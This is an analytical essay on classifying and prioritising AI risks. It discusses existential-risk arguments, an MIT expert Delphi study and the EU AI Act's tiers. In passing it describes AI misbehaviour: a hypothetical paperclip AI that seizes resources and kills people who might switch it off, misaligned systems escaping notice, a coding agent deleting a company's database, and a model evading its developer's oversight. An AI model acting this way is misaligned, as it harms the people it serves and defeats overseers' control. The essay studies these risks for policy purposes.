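| Biased hiring tool | Discrimination and toxicity | Environmental, social and ethical risks | Discrimination, if large-scale |
| Loss of entry-level programming jobs | Socio-economic and environmental harm | Environmental, social and ethical risks | Economy, if the effect on the labour market is large |
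| Campaign deepfakes | Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious usage | Information or democracy |
| Loss of control | AI system safety | Not among the 12 | Control |
| Concentration of power | Socio-economic and environmental harm | Split between geopolitical pressures and privacy and trust violations | Power |

Arda counts job losses, bias and environmental damage as political risks because they could cause unrest and destabilise governments. Chin would call the unrest a second-order effect, a consequence of the first harm. Both ways of classifying job loss are reasonable, but they lead to different policy goals. A policy that treats job loss as a socio-economic risk succeeds when people find decent work. If the risk is political, the goal is to prevent unrest, which a government might do with cash payments or police even if a generation of programmers never starts work.

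The systemic list first limits risks by size, then sorts them by kind. One employer's biased tool would probably be too small to qualify, while a tool that screens applicants for 156 employers, as the pymetrics software did, is more likely to. The list also has a separate category for irreversible change, which could overlap with almost any of the others. Slattery and colleagues count the list as covering 18 of their 24 subdomains, more than twice the median. Much of what people call ethical or socio-economic risk can therefore also count as systemic risk if it is large enough.

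### One overwhelming event or many smaller harms

Kasirzadeh argues that ethical and socio-economic harms can grow to threaten a whole society and even humanity's survival, and distinguishes two kinds of existential risk.

Decisive existential risk comes from one abrupt, overwhelming event. The usual example is Bostrom's thought experiment in which someone tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI seizes the world's resources to make paperclips and eliminates the humans who might switch it off. Kasirzadeh identifies three assumptions behind such stories: a single misaligned superintelligence starts the disruption, it can reach nearly every important system, and nothing resists strongly enough to stop it, so each gain makes the next one easier.

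Accumulative existential risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. The argument has five steps:

1. Many different AI systems do limited damage in different parts of society.
2. The economy, politics and the military depend on each other, so damage spreads between them.
3. The harms reinforce each other. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, and the government responds with more surveillance.
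4. As the damage builds up, society loses its ability to correct itself.
5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived then causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh doesn't assign it a probability.

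The first two steps are easy to accept. The hiring records and payroll data show limited damage in two areas, though the cause of the job losses is disputed, and financial crises regularly spread into politics. The last step is much harder to accept. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. But this shows only that a collapse could be widespread. An existential catastrophe must also be permanent. The world has largely recovered from the pandemic's disruption, and countries can also use their connections to help each other.

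Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is complicated, so a realistic model has to be too, and proposes warning signals and computer simulations. That is a sensible research programme, but until someone carries it out, nobody can say how close society is to the threshold.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the more modest claim that such AI could be an existential risk factor, a concept they borrow from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond, even if it could not end humanity's prospects itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might push them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

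Their argument depends on three premises: existing AI already changes politics and the flow of information, some of those changes make societies worse at handling large dangers, and some of those dangers are existential. For instance, algorithms that promote divisive posts may increase polarisation and spread false claims about vaccines, so that fewer people cooperate when a deadlier pandemic arrives. An AI arms race might draw money and attention away from other dangers and tempt developers to skip safety work. These effects don't require AI more advanced than what existed in 2022.

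This version is easier to defend because it doesn't require small harms to destroy civilisation by themselves. The pandemic or the nuclear war does that, and AI raises the odds. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a good case that harmful pathways exist, but they don't estimate how much AI raises the odds. They also deliberately set aside the ways AI could reduce existential risk, such as helping to design responses to these dangers, and they don't try to determine whether present AI raises or lowers existential risk overall.

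### Does every harm become existential?

Critics can object that these arguments would make almost any harm, however minor, an existential risk. A biased hiring tool, for example, could increase inequality, which could breed resentment, weaken democracy and leave a government less able to handle the next pandemic. A category that broad wouldn't help anyone decide which risks to address first, and it would give every campaigner a reason to call their issue existential.

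Kasirzadeh limits the claim to "critically significant" social risks and notes that some social and ethical risks have no existential implications. This answers the objection only if someone can say which harms are critical, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to later work.

A better answer is to keep a harm's kind separate from its consequences. Doctors call high blood pressure a risk factor for stroke, not a stroke, and they consider how much it raises a patient's chances of having one. Similarly, the hiring tool is still an ethical risk, and its contribution to existential risk, which may be tiny, should be estimated separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a pandemic ending humanity's prospects this century is 1 in 1,000. Disinformation that raises this chance by a fifth adds 1 in 5,000. A hiring tool that raises it by a millionth adds 1 in a billion. Both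 contribute to existential risk, but that is no reason to fund work on them equally.

This keeps the categories useful, but the real multipliers are unknown. Kasirzadeh could also reply that measuring each harm separately misses the third step of the argument, in which harms reinforce each other. Ten harms that each add very little might together add a lot. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how strongly such harms interact, an empirical question that relabelling them can't settle.

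The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk still has a practical use. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. A government that planned only for a sudden takeover would set up central control but might never consider a network of sector bodies.

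### Concentration of power under four labels

Concentration of power is the risk that a few companies, governments or people gain control of advanced AI and of the wealth and influence it brings. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists it under socio-economic and environmental harm, but parts of its full description fit each of the four kinds of harm. The description includes a handful of companies or governments monopolising the most valuable AI, AI that works badly for some language groups, and a totalitarian regime that may be extremely difficult to dismantle.

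How a risk is labelled affects what people do about it, because each kind of risk has its usual remedies. Remedies also differ by intent in Chin's tables, which list customer identity checks and stronger security for deliberate misuse, and better accountability and investigation of failures for unintentional harm. To see how the label matters for concentration of power, imagine that one company supplies the AI that a country's welfare office, insurers and hospitals use to make decisions.

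If the risk is ethical, the victims are the people the system wrongly turns down, perhaps because it handles their language poorly. An equality body or data-protection authority would probably demand audits, human review and a right of appeal. Those measures could help many people, but the company would keep its dominant position, which might even become more secure because a fairer system attracts fewer complaints.

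If the risk is socio-economic, the worry is high prices, weak rivals and profits that go to a few shareholders. A competition authority could block mergers or force the company to open its systems to competitors. A finance ministry could tax it more, which would move money to the public but leave the company in charge of the decisions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention the OECD's plan for a global minimum corporate tax, which would make it harder for multinationals to play countries off against each other.

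Political risks concern what a company can make a government do. When Australia proposed in February 2021 that platforms pay for the news they carry, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search service. The parties then reached an agreement. Arda uses the term "technopolar" for a world in which technology companies have this kind of power alongside states.

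Companies can also increase a government's power over its citizens. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe partnerships between Amazon's Ring doorbell business and more than 2,000 US police departments, and note that private companies can legitimise surveillance that would be unlawful if the state ran it. A competition authority might have no objection to a cheap and popular camera. Legislatures and courts are better placed to act, for example by requiring police to get a warrant for footage.

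Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that a repressive regime that lasted indefinitely would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. That definition includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so nobody would have to die. An ordinary dictatorship would not meet it, because other countries would remain free and the regime might eventually fall. AI surveillance could make a regime harder to remove by identifying opponents before they organise. The spread of that surveillance is well documented, but the claim that any regime could make itself permanent is speculative. Such a regime would have to be prevented in advance, because nobody would have the power to enforce a remedy afterwards. No existing regulator has a mandate to do this.

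These remedies can also work against each other. Breaking up a dominant AI company reduces its economic and political power, but it may create more developers who race one another and cut corners on safety. Central control modelled on non-proliferation could limit that race, but it would also put the most powerful systems in very few hands. For example, an arms-control expert might support a treaty that allowed only three laboratories to build advanced AI, while a competition lawyer might object that it created a cartel.

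## Scoring risks by likelihood and severity

A score that combines likelihood with severity lets an assessor rank a biased hiring tool against loss of control over AI without deciding which would happen first or what kind of harm each is. The assessor still needs a time horizon, but can use the same one for every risk.

### Turning a spread of outcomes into a number

The crudest score multiplies one probability by one severity. That works for a harm with only one possible size, such as losing a parcel. Most AI risks could turn out mild or terrible, so a better method divides the outcomes into levels and gives each level its own probability. The expected severity is the average level, weighted by those probabilities:

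expected severity = (1 × p₁) + (2 × p₂) + (3 × p₃) + (4 × p₄) + (5 × p₅)

Here p₁ is the probability of level 1 (negligible harm), p₅ is the probability of level 5 (catastrophic harm), and the five probabilities add up to 100 percent.

MIT FutureTech's online dashboard, *Severity × Likelihood*, gives the example of a risk with a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent of minor, 30 percent of substantial, 15 percent of severe and 5 percent of catastrophic harm. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), its expected severity is 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 2.55, about halfway between minor and substantial. The dashboard also plots the chance of substantial harm or worse, which is 30 + 15 + 5 = 50 percent. A third possible score is the chance of catastrophic harm alone, 5 percent. Anyone ranking risks has to choose among these scores, and the calculations don't determine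 which to use.

### How the Delphi study worked

The dashboard's data come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind the MIT expert ranking. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to score 24 risks, which are the subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds. Members answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway everyone else, and sharing reasons can clear up disagreements that arise only because members read a question differently. The method can't protect a panel from a mistake that all its members share.

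The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. Between rounds, the panel saw charts of the scores, one another's comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. The researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave a first guess unchanged.

Each expert scored only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of scorers ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among the five levels of harm according to how likely each was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their current practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

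The scale defines each level in ten areas of harm. Four of them, from MIT FutureTech, give a sense of the range:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference |
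| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

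The instructions required experts to score a risk that could do several kinds of harm by its most severe harm. A wave of scams that killed nobody but cost $200 billion would therefore count as catastrophic.

### What the panel answered

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance, on average, of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. The table shows the five with the highest expected severity. The mitigated figure for false information comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press account of the study.

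| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |

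"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities, such as deception, weapons design or self-copying, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own misbehaviour. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe: the three in the table at 11 or 12 percent, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). None of the 24 risks fell below 5 percent.

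The risks with the highest chance of catastrophe generally fell the most. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons: experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or higher numbers may have more room to fall. They can't separate these explanations, but room to fall can't account for every difference between risks. According to PPC Land, environmental harm started at 17 percent, almost the same as competitive dynamics, but fell only to 12 percent while competitive dynamics fell to 7.

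The panel's comments suggest that the gap between the two risks' scores comes from how tractable each risk seemed. One expert thought developers could calm the race fairly easily, for instance by setting up a jointly owned insurance company to police each other. Another expected data centres and large models to go on consuming energy. But different groups of experts scored the two risks, 68 for one and 34 for the other, so some of the gap could be chance.

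### The same answers in a different order

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same expected severity, 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe are 21.5 and 16.6 percent respectively. A minister ranking them by expected severity would treat them as equals, but ranking by chance of catastrophe would put dangerous capabilities first. The intervals overlap, so even that order is less certain than the decimals suggest.

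Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, is the study's closest category to loss of control. The panel gave it roughly a 17 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.8 percent for false information. Of the two, however, only false information is in the top five by expected severity.

For example, one panellist, whose comment mentions hiring software, gave discrimination by AI a 70 percent chance of substantial harm and a 30 percent chance of severe harm. By contrast, a hypothetical person scoring loss of control might give it an 80 percent chance of negligible harm and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, with nothing in between.

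| Scoring rule | Discrimination | Loss of control | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected severity | 3.3 | 1.8 | Discrimination |
| Chance of substantial harm or worse | 100% | 20% | Discrimination |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0% | 20% | Loss of control |
| Expected financial loss | $0.3 billion | $20 billion | Loss of control |

The last row assumes losses of $10 million for substantial harm, $1 billion for severe harm and $100 billion for a catastrophe. By that measure, loss of control is about 65 times worse, although its expected severity is only a little over half as high.

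This is because the levels go up by one while the losses they represent multiply. The upper limits of the first four levels are $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion, so each is a hundred times the one before. Moving an outcome from negligible to minor adds one point, and so does moving it from severe to catastrophic, even though the second move adds at least $90 billion in losses. Averaging the levels is roughly like averaging the number of zeros in the losses, so the result reflects the typical outcome reasonably well but the total damage poorly.

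The scale also stops at 5, so human extinction gets the same score as a loss of $100 billion. If someone gives loss of control a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a 99 percent chance of negligible harm, its expected severity is 1.04, which would put it at the bottom of almost any list. The score is the same even if the catastrophe that person has in mind is extinction.

An equality regulator deciding where to send inspectors should probably rank risks by the chance of substantial harm or worse. An emergency-planning office should rank them by the chance of catastrophe, because its job is to prepare for events that are unlikely in any given year.

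The order changed again when all 272 experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Of these experts, 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the highest share for any risk. Overreliance on AI came 8th, although it was 20th by expected severity. Here the experts also voted on risks outside their specialty, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that they may have weighed concerns the scale doesn't capture.

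### What counts as a catastrophe?

The top level, "catastrophic harm", starts at either one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a headline figure of 21.5 percent does not mean a one-in-five chance of a million deaths. Treating the two thresholds as equivalent values each death at $100,000, far less than governments usually assume when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Saeri and colleagues accept that the definitions are not equivalent, and say that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

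One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 lose a year's work, the loss is $100 billion. That meets the financial threshold for a catastrophe, though it could happen on the way to a future in which nearly everyone is better off. The 11 percent for inequality and unemployment may therefore include some bad but recoverable years in the labour market.

The same panellist asked where to put losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, which the scale doesn't cover. The gap arose when the team tested the survey on six experts. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but some risks already cause more damage than that every year, so the team raised the threshold without changing the level below.

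Even a $100 billion threshold may be too low to exclude ordinary losses. Several comments on scams and cyberattacks put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and argue that the world has already passed it. The question doesn't specify whether the harm must come from one event or can accumulate over the whole period. An expert who adds up losses could reasonably rate a catastrophe from fraud as nearly certain, while one who pictures a single disaster might put the chance at 1 percent. A panel of these two experts would average about 50 percent, an estimate neither of them holds.

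It is also unclear how much of the harm AI has to cause for the harm to count. In a comment on Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post announcing the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause and not just AI. If they would change little, AI may not have increased these risks at all, and may just be present in everything by now, including things that were already dangerous.

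One panellist made a similar point about the statistical formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups, so those patients miss out on transplants and some die. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance might not cover, they could be worse off without the formula. Should an assessor count all the deaths, or only the difference in deaths between the two methods?

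Decisions about AI should depend on how much harm it adds, and the study has no baseline from which to calculate that. I expect the missing baseline to affect fraud and environmental harm most, because both were enormous problems before modern AI. It hardly affects misalignment, which doesn't exist without AI.

### How much weight the percentages can bear

The percentages are averages of opinions. A 20 percent average could mean that every expert said 20 percent, or that one in five was certain and the rest saw no danger. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and they didn't apply their test for consensus to the severity scores. The averages therefore don't show that the panel agreed that 18 risks have a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

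The experts' comments on misalignment differed widely. One expected that by 2030 models would complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and thought that misaligned systems could escape notice and attack critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems, each causing limited damage. Others doubted that AI has goals of its own.

Readers also can't add the percentages together, because the categories can overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, warns against combining the percentages into one figure. Suppose 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent,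 if the risks were independent, but 10 percent if the same disaster would set off all 18.

The count of 18 could easily have been different. The interval for false information runs from 8.9 to 18.1 percent, so a slightly different panel could have put it below the 10 percent line. Saeri and colleagues use that line only as a reference level, and say that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it.

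The numbers may also be too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and each scored the risks closest to their own work. In earlier research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but their definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, which could explain most of the gap. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but by that loose standard a forecast of 2.2 percent would be consistent with an estimate of 21.5 percent.

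The mitigated figures are also weak because the survey described pragmatic mitigations in a single sentence, to avoid tying experts to a particular policy. One expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another strict licensing. The experts also didn't estimate what any measure would cost or how well it would work. Suppose a government can spend $10 million either on cutting the risk of one catastrophe from 12 to 11 percent or on cutting the risk of another from 5 to 1 percent. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the second option is the better use of the money, even though a ranking by danger would place the first risk higher.

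The MIT paper argues that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. The claim is plainly right for a catastrophe that kills a million people, but less clear for a $100 billion loss that builds up through thousands of scams. The paper supports it with US guidelines on dam safety, but an engineer can assess a dam by inspecting the structure and studying flood records, and nobody can do the equivalent for most of these 24 risks.

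### Catastrophe inside the near-term tier

The three-row scheme encourages people to put the largest harms in the long-term tier and respond to them with research. The Delphi panel considered only the period to 2030 and gave most of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. On these figures, catastrophic harm belongs at least partly in the near-term tier.

That conclusion holds even if the panel overestimated dangerous capabilities tenfold, which would still leave about a 2 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. At that probability, the expected loss from a disaster that kills a million people is 20,000 lives, enough to justify serious preparation now. For a disaster that causes $100 billion in losses, the expected loss is $2 billion, which would pay for a good deal of testing and security work.

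The study provides much less evidence about existential risk. Its top level includes both extinction and financial losses, and the scores don't show how much of the 21.5 percent experts assigned to extinction. Someone can believe without contradiction that an AI-assisted cyberattack might cost $100 billion by 2028 and that a permanent loss of human control is decades away, if it ever happens.

Loss of control may need two entries on a government's list of risks. One panellist describes a coding agent that deletes a company's database while trying to complete its task, and imagines the same thing happening to an aviation agency's passenger records. Failures like that belong in the near-term tier, and the response is to limit access, keep backups and test shutdown procedures. Permanent loss of control can stay in the long-term tier, with a separate estimate of how long its safeguards would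 take to build.

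## How laws and company policies turn tiers into duties

If a tier imposes duties, companies must be able to tell whether their products belong in it. The vendor of a hiring tool knows what its software is for, and an AI laboratory can calculate how much computing power it used to train a model, but neither can know what year a harm will occur. Lawmakers and companies therefore rarely base binding tiers on time horizons. The European Union sorts AI mainly by use, and AI developers sort it by what a model can do. Both also set dates for when duties start, but those dates don't depend on when anyone expects the harm to occur.

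### The EU AI Act, category by category

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers AI sold or used in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. A vendor of hiring software is a provider, and an employer who buys it is a deployer.

The first tier is prohibited practices. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans selling or using AI for a list of purposes, such as building face-recognition databases from scraped photos, or reading employees' emotions from their faces except for medical or safety reasons. A system is in this tier if it does anything on the list, and the only duty is to stop. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that removes dangerous toys from sale, do most of the checking. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide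 turnover, whichever is higher.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include employment, education, credit and policing. Systems that do only a minor task in one of those areas can be exempt, unless they profile people.

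Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign someone competent to supervise, and tell the people affected. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system before sale without an outside inspector, and a national authority can check it afterwards. *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, counts 30 articles on high-risk systems, compared with six on general-purpose AI and one each on prohibited practices and transparency.

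The AI Act's transparency duties depend on what a user sees. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, deployers must label deepfakes, and providers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. These rules began to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act the same day, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

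AI systems that fall outside the other tiers, such as spam filters, are usually called "minimal risk." Companies have almost no duties for these systems beyond a general one to help their staff understand AI, though other laws still apply.

General-purpose models have separate rules because they have no single use to classify. All providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A stricter class covers models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The AI Office checks compliance, and the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

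A model presumptively belongs in the stricter class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb estimates the total:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Training one with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, since better methods let smaller models catch up with larger ones. The Commission can therefore classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a provider can argue that a model above it poses none.

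The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A planned training run can thus put a model in the class before the model exists, based on a forecast that the provider can make by multiplication.

The categories can also overlap, so one product can fall under more than one set of duties. A company might, for example, use four AI products to recruit. Software that infers candidates' emotions from video interviews is prohibited, software that ranks candidates is high-risk, and candidates must be told that the chatbot answering their questions is an AI. A program that only converts résumés to a common format is probably exempt from the high-risk duties. If the chatbot also ranks candidates, both the disclosure duty and the high-risk duties apply.

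### The four cases under the Act

| Case | Category | When duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | High-risk use | December 2027 |
| Loss of entry-level programming jobs | None | Never |
| Campaign deepfakes | Transparency duties | August 2026; December 2026 for marks from older generators |
| Loss of control | General-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

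These dates are almost the reverse of the order in which the harms occur. The duties for loss of control, the most distant of the four, started first. The hiring tool's duties start last, although the pymetrics records show harm from as early as 2018.

If the employers in those records had been recruiting in Europe, the software would be high-risk under the Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating job candidates. The vendor couldn't claim the exception for minor tasks, since the software profiles each applicant. But the Act's duty to examine data for bias doesn't set a pass mark like the American four-fifths test or specify whether to test each job separately. The pymetrics results pass that test when pooled but fail it for many individual positions, so a vendor could document the reassuring pooled result in good faith. Technical standards could close this gap, but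 they are late.

Testing for bias also requires data on race or ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus, lets employers use such data to find and correct bias where strictly necessary, provided they secure it and delete it afterwards. Vendors of high-risk systems already had this permission. The permission doesn't require employers to look for bias.

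For campaign deepfakes, the Act works better on honest users than on forgers. A party that publishes a deepfake has to label it. Someone who makes one as a private hobby is not a deployer, so has no such duty, and someone who wants to deceive voters will ignore it. A labelling rule would hardly have helped in the Slovak case of 2023. A machine-readable mark might have let a platform detect the recording, if the generator had added one and nobody had removed it. Annex III also lists AI intended to influence how people vote, so a persuasion tool sold to campaigns would be high-risk, but a general video generator would not.

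Job loss has no tier because the high-risk list covers uses that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and losing a job to a more productive competitor normally endangers none of these. Suppose a company dismisses 50 junior programmers. Software that chose which 50 to dismiss would be high-risk, because dismissal decisions are on the list. If coding assistants made all 50 unnecessary, the job losses would trigger no duties. The legal definition of systemic risk mentions effects on "society as a whole", which could arguably include a large shock to the labour market. But the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that every signatory must assess, and unemployment is not among them.

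Loss of control is one of the four risks, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The Act exempts military and national-security uses, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Signatories to the code agree to assess risks during development, but the code is voluntary. A model might therefore evade its developer's oversight in the laboratory before the Act's full duties applied. A coding agent deleting a company's database, an everyday failure that one MIT panellist described, usually falls under minimal risk.

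### How often is the category unclear?

A company needs to know which risk category its AI system falls into before it can work out its duties. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study from a German organisation that promotes AI in business, tried to classify more than 100 company systems while the law was still in draft. It put 18 percent in the high-risk category and 42 percent in the low-risk one, but could not classify the other 40 percent. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 percent.

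Those figures are now mostly of historical interest. The notes to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* say that the 2023 analysis did not consider the exception for minor tasks, and that most of the systems came from industry. The researchers also lacked details about some systems that the companies themselves would have.

*Risky Business Safe Bets*, the institute's study of German AI start-ups, had a smaller share of unclear cases. It could not conclusively classify 69 of 628 start-ups, or 11 percent. Of the remaining 559, 48.3 percent were low-risk, 26.3 percent had transparency duties and 25.4 percent were high-risk. None was prohibited. The high-risk share of the whole sample would be about 23 percent if none of the unclear cases were high-risk, and about 34 percent if all of them were. Both figures are well above the 5 to 15 percent that the Commission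 expected when it proposed the law in 2021, though start-ups may not be typical of all AI.

The fall from 40 to 11 percent doesn't show that the law became clearer, because the two samples differ. Researchers did the sorting in both studies, so the results only approximate how often a company is unsure which tier its own product belongs in. A vendor that guesses wrong may pay for paperwork it doesn't need or, if it guessed "low-risk," face a fine.

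Official guidance on classification came late. The Act gave the Commission until February 2026 to publish it, but according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission published only a draft that spring and took comments until June 23, 40 days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start.

### The Digital Omnibus

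The Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before that deadline, and moved it. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, lists the main dates.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
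| Machine-readable marks from generators already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" and AI-made child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The amending law also narrowed the high-risk category. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. The law moved AI in machinery largely to separate machinery rules.

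The official reasons for the delay are practical. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for compliance, and many national authorities weren't ready. The European Union concluded that keeping the old date would raise companies' compliance costs without enough justification. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) also presents the change as part of a drive for competitiveness. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law, gave legal certainty as the aim.

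The missing standards are a good reason to delay some of the duties. A vendor that doesn't know whether to test for bias job by job or across all jobs can spend heavily on the wrong test. But the delay also covers duties that need no technical standard, such as an employer's duty to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help assess them. Lawmakers could have kept those on the old timetable. The EU's data-protection authorities raised a similar concern in their January 2026 opinion, and digital-rights groups such as EDRi opposed the wider package as a rollback of protection.

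The 16-month delay leaves applicants less protected. At the rate in the pymetrics records, one vendor of that size would process roughly 1.4 million applications in that time. Discrimination and privacy law still protects those applicants, but they would have to discover any violation themselves, without the documentation that the Act would have required.

Some effects will outlast the delay, because a system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A vendor that launches in November 2027 could in principle sell the same version for years without meeting the duties. The exemption may matter less for software than for machines, because vendors update software often. But it gives them a reason to avoid large updates, including ones that would reduce bias.

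The new dates may also slip. The Commission first proposed to start the duties once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. The final law fixes the dates, which makes planning easier, but if the standards are still missing in autumn 2027, lawmakers will again have to decide whether to delay the duties. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause, since the other duties continue.

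By contrast, the ban on nudification apps, which produce realistic sexual or nude images of identifiable people without their consent, began to apply within about a year of the Commission's original proposal. That proposal had not included the ban. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that it became applicable on December 2, 2026.

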